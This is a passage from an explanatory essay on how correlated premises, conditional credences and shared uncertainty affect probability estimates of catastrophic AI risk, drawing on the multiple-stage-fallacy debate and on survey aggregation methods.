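In a causal model, an analyst can leave out the arrow between two boxes if neither directly affects the other and no unlisted common cause affects both. Suppose two developers in different countries share no staff, code or data, and each has a 20% chance of building a misaligned system. A causal graph needs no arrow between the two projects because nothing connects them. In a belief network, the analyst has to ask whether learning how one project turned out would change their credence that the other system is misaligned, and it probably would. Each project might have a 35% chance of producing a misaligned system if alignment is hard,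 and a 5% chance if it is easy. If the analyst thinks hard and easy are equally likely, learning that the first system is misaligned raises their credence that the second is too from 20% to 31%.

Shared evidence can link two boxes in the same way, for instance when the estimates for both come from one benchmark. The link can also come from a shared assumption, such as that future AI systems will resemble today's, or from a general outlook on how well institutions cope with new dangers. Anyone multiplying the probabilities to get a credence has to account for these links, though someone checking only which events affect which could reasonably ignore them.

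### Two warning signs

Drawing arrows from evidence to conclusion can create an independence that nobody intended. Suppose the developer in the three-claim example runs two tests. Each shows warning signs with probability 0.6 if the system is misaligned and 0.1 if it isn't, so either test alone shows them 20% of the time. If misalignment causes both signs and nothing else connects the tests,

P(both signs) = 0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.08

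An argument map would have an arrow from each sign to misalignment. Read as a Bayesian network, W₁ → M ← W₂ has a collider at M, which makes the signs independent:

P(both signs) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

A developer that withholds a system only when both tests show warning signs would then expect to withhold 4% of its systems, but the correct figure is 8%. The credence in misalignment is 90% after two warning signs, 40% after one and about 5% after none. Even if the analyst enters these correctly, the support graph gives an overall credence of 19.4% instead of 20%, because it uses the wrong frequency for each combination of test results.

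Adding an arrow from W₁ to W₂ corrects the graph. The table for W₂ then gives the second sign a probability of 0.40 after a first sign and 0.15 otherwise, so the probability of both signs is 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.08, the correct value. The arrow is there because seeing one sign raises the probability of misalignment, and therefore of the other sign, even though neither test affects the other.

The decision analyst Ross Shachter gave a general rule for reversing an arrow without changing the joint distribution, which applies when no other directed path joins the two boxes. Each box takes on the other's parents. In W₁ ← M → W₂, reversing the first arrow adds no others, because neither M nor W₁ has any other parents. But M now has W₁ as a parent, so reversing the arrow from M to W₂ makes W₁ a parent of W₂ as well. With only one warning sign, no extra arrow was needed, which is why the support graph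 W → M → C could reproduce every credence.

The extra arrows increase the number of probabilities an analyst must specify. With two signs, the causal graph needs five and the repaired support graph needs seven, as many as an unrestricted joint distribution. With ten signs, the figures are 21 and 2,047. Laskey notes that ordering variables by causality generally gives more conditional independence than other orderings, and mentions Pearl's suggestion that people may think in terms of causes for this reason. So even an analyst who only wants credences has a practical reason to draw the arrows from cause to effect.

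MTAIR's classifier for analogies assumes that the analogies are independent only given whether the hypothesis is true. Even this assumption can fail, for example if the arguments from human evolution and from the neocortex both rest on the same theory of intelligence. Counting each at full strength would then overstate their combined evidence.

### Six premises and one outlook

In a long chain of premises, the error can be much larger. Suppose an analyst is torn between two outlooks. On the pessimistic one, each of six premises in an argument for catastrophe has a probability of 0.8, and on the optimistic one each has a probability of 0.2. Within either outlook the premises are independent. The analyst gives the outlooks equal weight, so every premise taken alone has a credence of 0.5. Multiplying those credences gives

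0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The right answer averages over the two outlooks:

0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13.1%

The chain rule also gives 13.1%, as long as each credence after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. Every premise that turns out true is evidence for the pessimistic outlook, and so for the later premises.

| Premise | Weight on the pessimistic outlook beforehand | Credence given the earlier premises | Credence in all premises so far |
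|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 68% | 34% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 26% |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% | 16.4% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 80% | 13.1% |

It is easy to make only part of this adjustment. An analyst who raises the credence to 68% after the first premise and then leaves it there gets 7.3%, a little over half the right figure. The premises in the example need not affect one another, so a causal graph with no arrows between them could correctly describe how the world works, and multiplying its probabilities would still give one-eighth of the right figure.

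### The multiple-stage fallacy

*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is named for arguments that make an outcome look improbable this way. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% probability, and arrived at about 2%. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had done the first four. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of doing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74%. In the example with two outlooks, the chance that the last two premises are true, given that the first four are, is 64%.

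Yudkowsky blames the errors that Carlsmith later warned of in his own report: credences that are not fully conditional, overlooked routes to the same outcome, and reluctance to give extreme probabilities. He thinks that even people who know the credences should be conditional update less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one. The markets' 74% required probabilities of about 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, and he points out how overconfident those figures would have sounded without a market behind them.

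One surprising nomination doesn't show that the method usually fails, and Yudkowsky's other example is disputed. It was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work for him. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that each of his probabilities was conditional on every earlier step having succeeded. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulation of him would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would have cheap computers. He concedes that nobody can fully imagine themselves into such a world, and that his first version gave too much weight to failure for "other" reasons. But he defends the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he says it works much better there than guessing the total.

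That success is weaker support than it looks. A business can measure the rate at each step among the customers who reached it, so its figures are already conditional on the earlier steps. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and then estimate the next one. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated the difficulty with Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that freezing him and keeping him frozen would go well. If it did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become big and successful, which would change nearly all the later probabilities at once.

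Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares applied the criticism to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that trying to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for his shorter version with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the format. Carlsmith's figures don't fit this very well, because dropping from six premises to three should have raised his answer, but it fell from 5.1% to 4.6%. However, he knew the first answer when he chose the second set of credences, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

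Soares gives 77% for the three premises and 69% for the six, and takes the gap as a sign that he hasn't fully escaped the fallacy himself. The gap doesn't necessarily show this, because the longer argument should have a lower probability anyway, though perhaps not 8 points lower.

His stronger point is that the result depends on which outcome is broken into a long list of conditions. Someone could equally say that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent about it. Credences of 50%, 75% and 60% would then make survival only 22.5% likely. Carlsmith replies that this depends on whether survival requires all three, since humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare. The reply is fair, and it means that the dispute is partly about which routes to each outcome exist, which careful conditioning cannot settle.

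Carlsmith agrees that a good argument should turn whatever drives the correlations between its premises into a premise of its own. In Trump's case, that might be "Trump is actually a really effective campaigner", with some allowance for his winning even if he isn't. For AI, Carlsmith doubts that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he can find is "more epistemically-flavored": Yudkowsky may be right about things in general. A belief network needs an arrow for that link, even though a causal model would not include one.

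A more recent exchange shows that saying the right words about conditioning doesn't end the argument. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6%, by multiplying the probabilities that things go wrong at each of five stages:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Bentham's Bulldog wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the earlier failures. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replies that this doesn't help if one then takes an "outside view" of each stage separately. By that method, a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years would imply a 63% chance of catastrophe. The problem could arise with the two figures of 0.3, which are the probabilities that ordinary training fails to align AI systems and that more sophisticated methods then fail too. If ordinary training failed, that would be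 some evidence that alignment is hard, so the second probability should be higher than it would be without that failure. The 0.3 may already include this increase, since Bentham's Bulldog could have started from a lower figure, but readers can't tell from the product.

### How large the gap is in practice

Forecasters sometimes estimate the probability of all the premises together as well as each one separately, so the two can be compared. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reports that a group of superforecasters put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%, while multiplying their median answers for the individual premises gives 0.2%.

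Medians can produce a fivefold gap even if no forecaster commits the fallacy. Suppose three forecasters answer two questions. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median of those products is 9%, and each forecaster could still be consistent.

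Alex Bates's survey of 42 people, which he describes in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), found a smaller gap. When asked directly for the probability that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence, respondents gave an average of 23.2%. Multiplying their average answers for the separate steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The direct estimates are higher, as Yudkowsky would predict, but by a quarter to a third rather than a factor of eight. People may, however, adjust a direct estimate to fit the answers they have just given for the steps.

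### Independent events and independent uncertainties

Bates, who posts online as Froolow, instead concluded from his survey that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, with 1.6% as his best estimate, and that people who worry about AI systematically overestimate it. He used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study the apparent absence of alien civilisations. For each step, he drew an answer at random from the survey responses. He then multiplied the answers together and repeated the process many times. Most of the products were small, because one low answer is enough to make a product low.

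This argument concerns independence between uncertain probabilities, not between events. Two such probabilities are independent if learning the right value for one wouldn't change someone's view of the other. In the six-premise example, if a separate coin toss rather than a shared outlook sets each premise's probability at 0.8 or 0.2, the median product is 0.8³ × 0.2³, or about 0.4%. Multiplying the six averages gives about 1.6%, and this gap is Bates's effect. The mean product, however, still exactly equals the product of the averages.

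Decisions depend on the mean risk, which hardly moves when the median falls, as Martin and his co-authors showed with Carlsmith's figures. The two outlooks described earlier imply a risk of either 26.2% or 0.006%. Someone who finds them equally plausible should pay about 13 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if all six premises are true. Under the geometric mean of the odds, the kind of average behind Bates's 1.6%, the ticket would be worth half a cent.

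*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also explains why the method worked for estimating how likely it is that our galaxy contains no other detectable civilisation. That probability is the share of the distribution that lies below one civilisation, and wider uncertainty increases that share. The probability of a catastrophe is instead the average of a distribution. Bates still has a point about research priorities, because if some unknown fact makes the risk either very high or very low, finding out which would be very useful.

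But the mean stays level only if the uncertainties are independent. For two uncertain probabilities x and y,

mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y

The covariance is positive if x tends to be high when y is. With a shared outlook, the first two premises have a covariance of 0.09, so the mean of their product is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 instead of 0.25. Martin and his co-authors say that the covariances in Carlsmith's argument are probably not zero, and that their model doesn't represent them. The model therefore can't show that more uncertainty raises the estimated risk when the premises share that uncertainty.

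The answers from Bates's own respondents suggest the effect is considerable. His method shuffles these answers, so one person's answer about alignment might be multiplied by another's answer about whether AI could take over. Keeping each person's answers together raises the best estimate from 1.6% to about 2.3% and nearly doubles the mean, although missing answers account for some of the difference.

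An analyst shouldn't correct for the same correlation twice. The credences in the table (50%, 68%, 76% and so on) already include the covariance, because multiplying the first two gives their joint probability, 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. If Carlsmith's credences are truly conditional, his 5% needs no adjustment for correlation, however uncertain he is about each of them.

Shared uncertainty also matters for safeguards. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) discusses a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that resembles the "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents, in which a disaster has to get through every layer of protection. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour one possibility over another, the relations between the layers make the probability of doom higher than it first seems. A simple case shows how large such an effect can be. Suppose four layers have unknown failure rates,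 with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability that all four layers fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, if the rates are independent, but 20% if the layers share a single unknown rate.

### What current models assume

According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection, so the estimates for different steps of an attack should rise and fall together. Modellers understandably ignore this because few experts could give a sensible correlation for each of the 45 pairs in a ten-parameter model. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one with five parameters has only 10.

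How much the independence assumption matters depends on how wide the uncertainty is. In the ransomware scenario, suppose AI is equally likely to multiply the success rate of a technical step by 1.2 or leave it unchanged. If this is decided separately for each of the five steps, successful attacks rise by 61% on average. If AI helps with all the steps or none, they rise by 74%. The averages are fairly close, but the chance of the worst case, in which attacks increase about two and a half times, rises from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2, so assuming independence would badly mislead a regulator who cares about the worst case.

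### Putting the correlation back

The most informative remedy is to add a box for whatever the premises have in common. In the six-premise example, a box for the outlook with an arrow to each premise requires 13 numbers, one for the outlook and two for each premise. Listing the six credences and a correlation for each of the 15 pairs would take 21 numbers and still wouldn't determine the probability that all six premises are true. An expert may also find it easier to estimate how likely a premise is if AI progress is sudden than to estimate a correlation coefficient.

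The new box needs a label, because it may not be a cause. It could represent the speed of AI progress, which a policy might change, or whether the pessimists are right in general, which no policy can change. Setting it to "optimistic" in software would cut the risk from 13.1% to 0.006%, but only by assuming that the optimists are right.

A modeller who doesn't know the common factor can use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one without changing any of them. The most common kind gives every premise a hidden score from a bell curve and counts the premise as true if the score is high enough. With six premises at 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores, the probability that all are true is 1/7, or 14.3%, close to the 13.1% from the two outlooks. The modeller no longer has to describe the outlooks but does have to choose the correlation, and the answer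 ranges from 1.6% at a correlation of 0 to 50% at a correlation of 1. Jackson and colleagues warn that extensions like this can introduce so much new uncertainty that they defeat their own purpose. A copula also doesn't show why the premises tend to be true together, so it can't help anyone decide where to act.

Bounds require no such choice because they hold whatever the correlations. The probability that several claims are all true can't exceed that of the least likely one, and the lower bound is 1 minus the total doubt. For the seven-part safety case, with 99.3% confidence in each part, the range is 95.1% to 99.3%, which is narrow enough to use. For six premises at 50%, it is 0 to 50%. Ruling out negative correlations would raise the lower end to 1.6%, but the range would still be too wide to help a decision-maker much. Bounds are therefore much more useful for checking an argument that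 something is safe than for estimating the risk from a chain of doubtful premises.

Jackson and colleagues also favour running several models with different structures and comparing or averaging their results, as weather forecasters do. They argue that confidence should increase if the models agree, but how much depends on whether the models are independent. Two models with different diagrams may use estimates from the same few experts or the same language model, and both may leave out the same correlations. To check for shared sources, teams could list the source of every estimate and count how many sources the models have in common.
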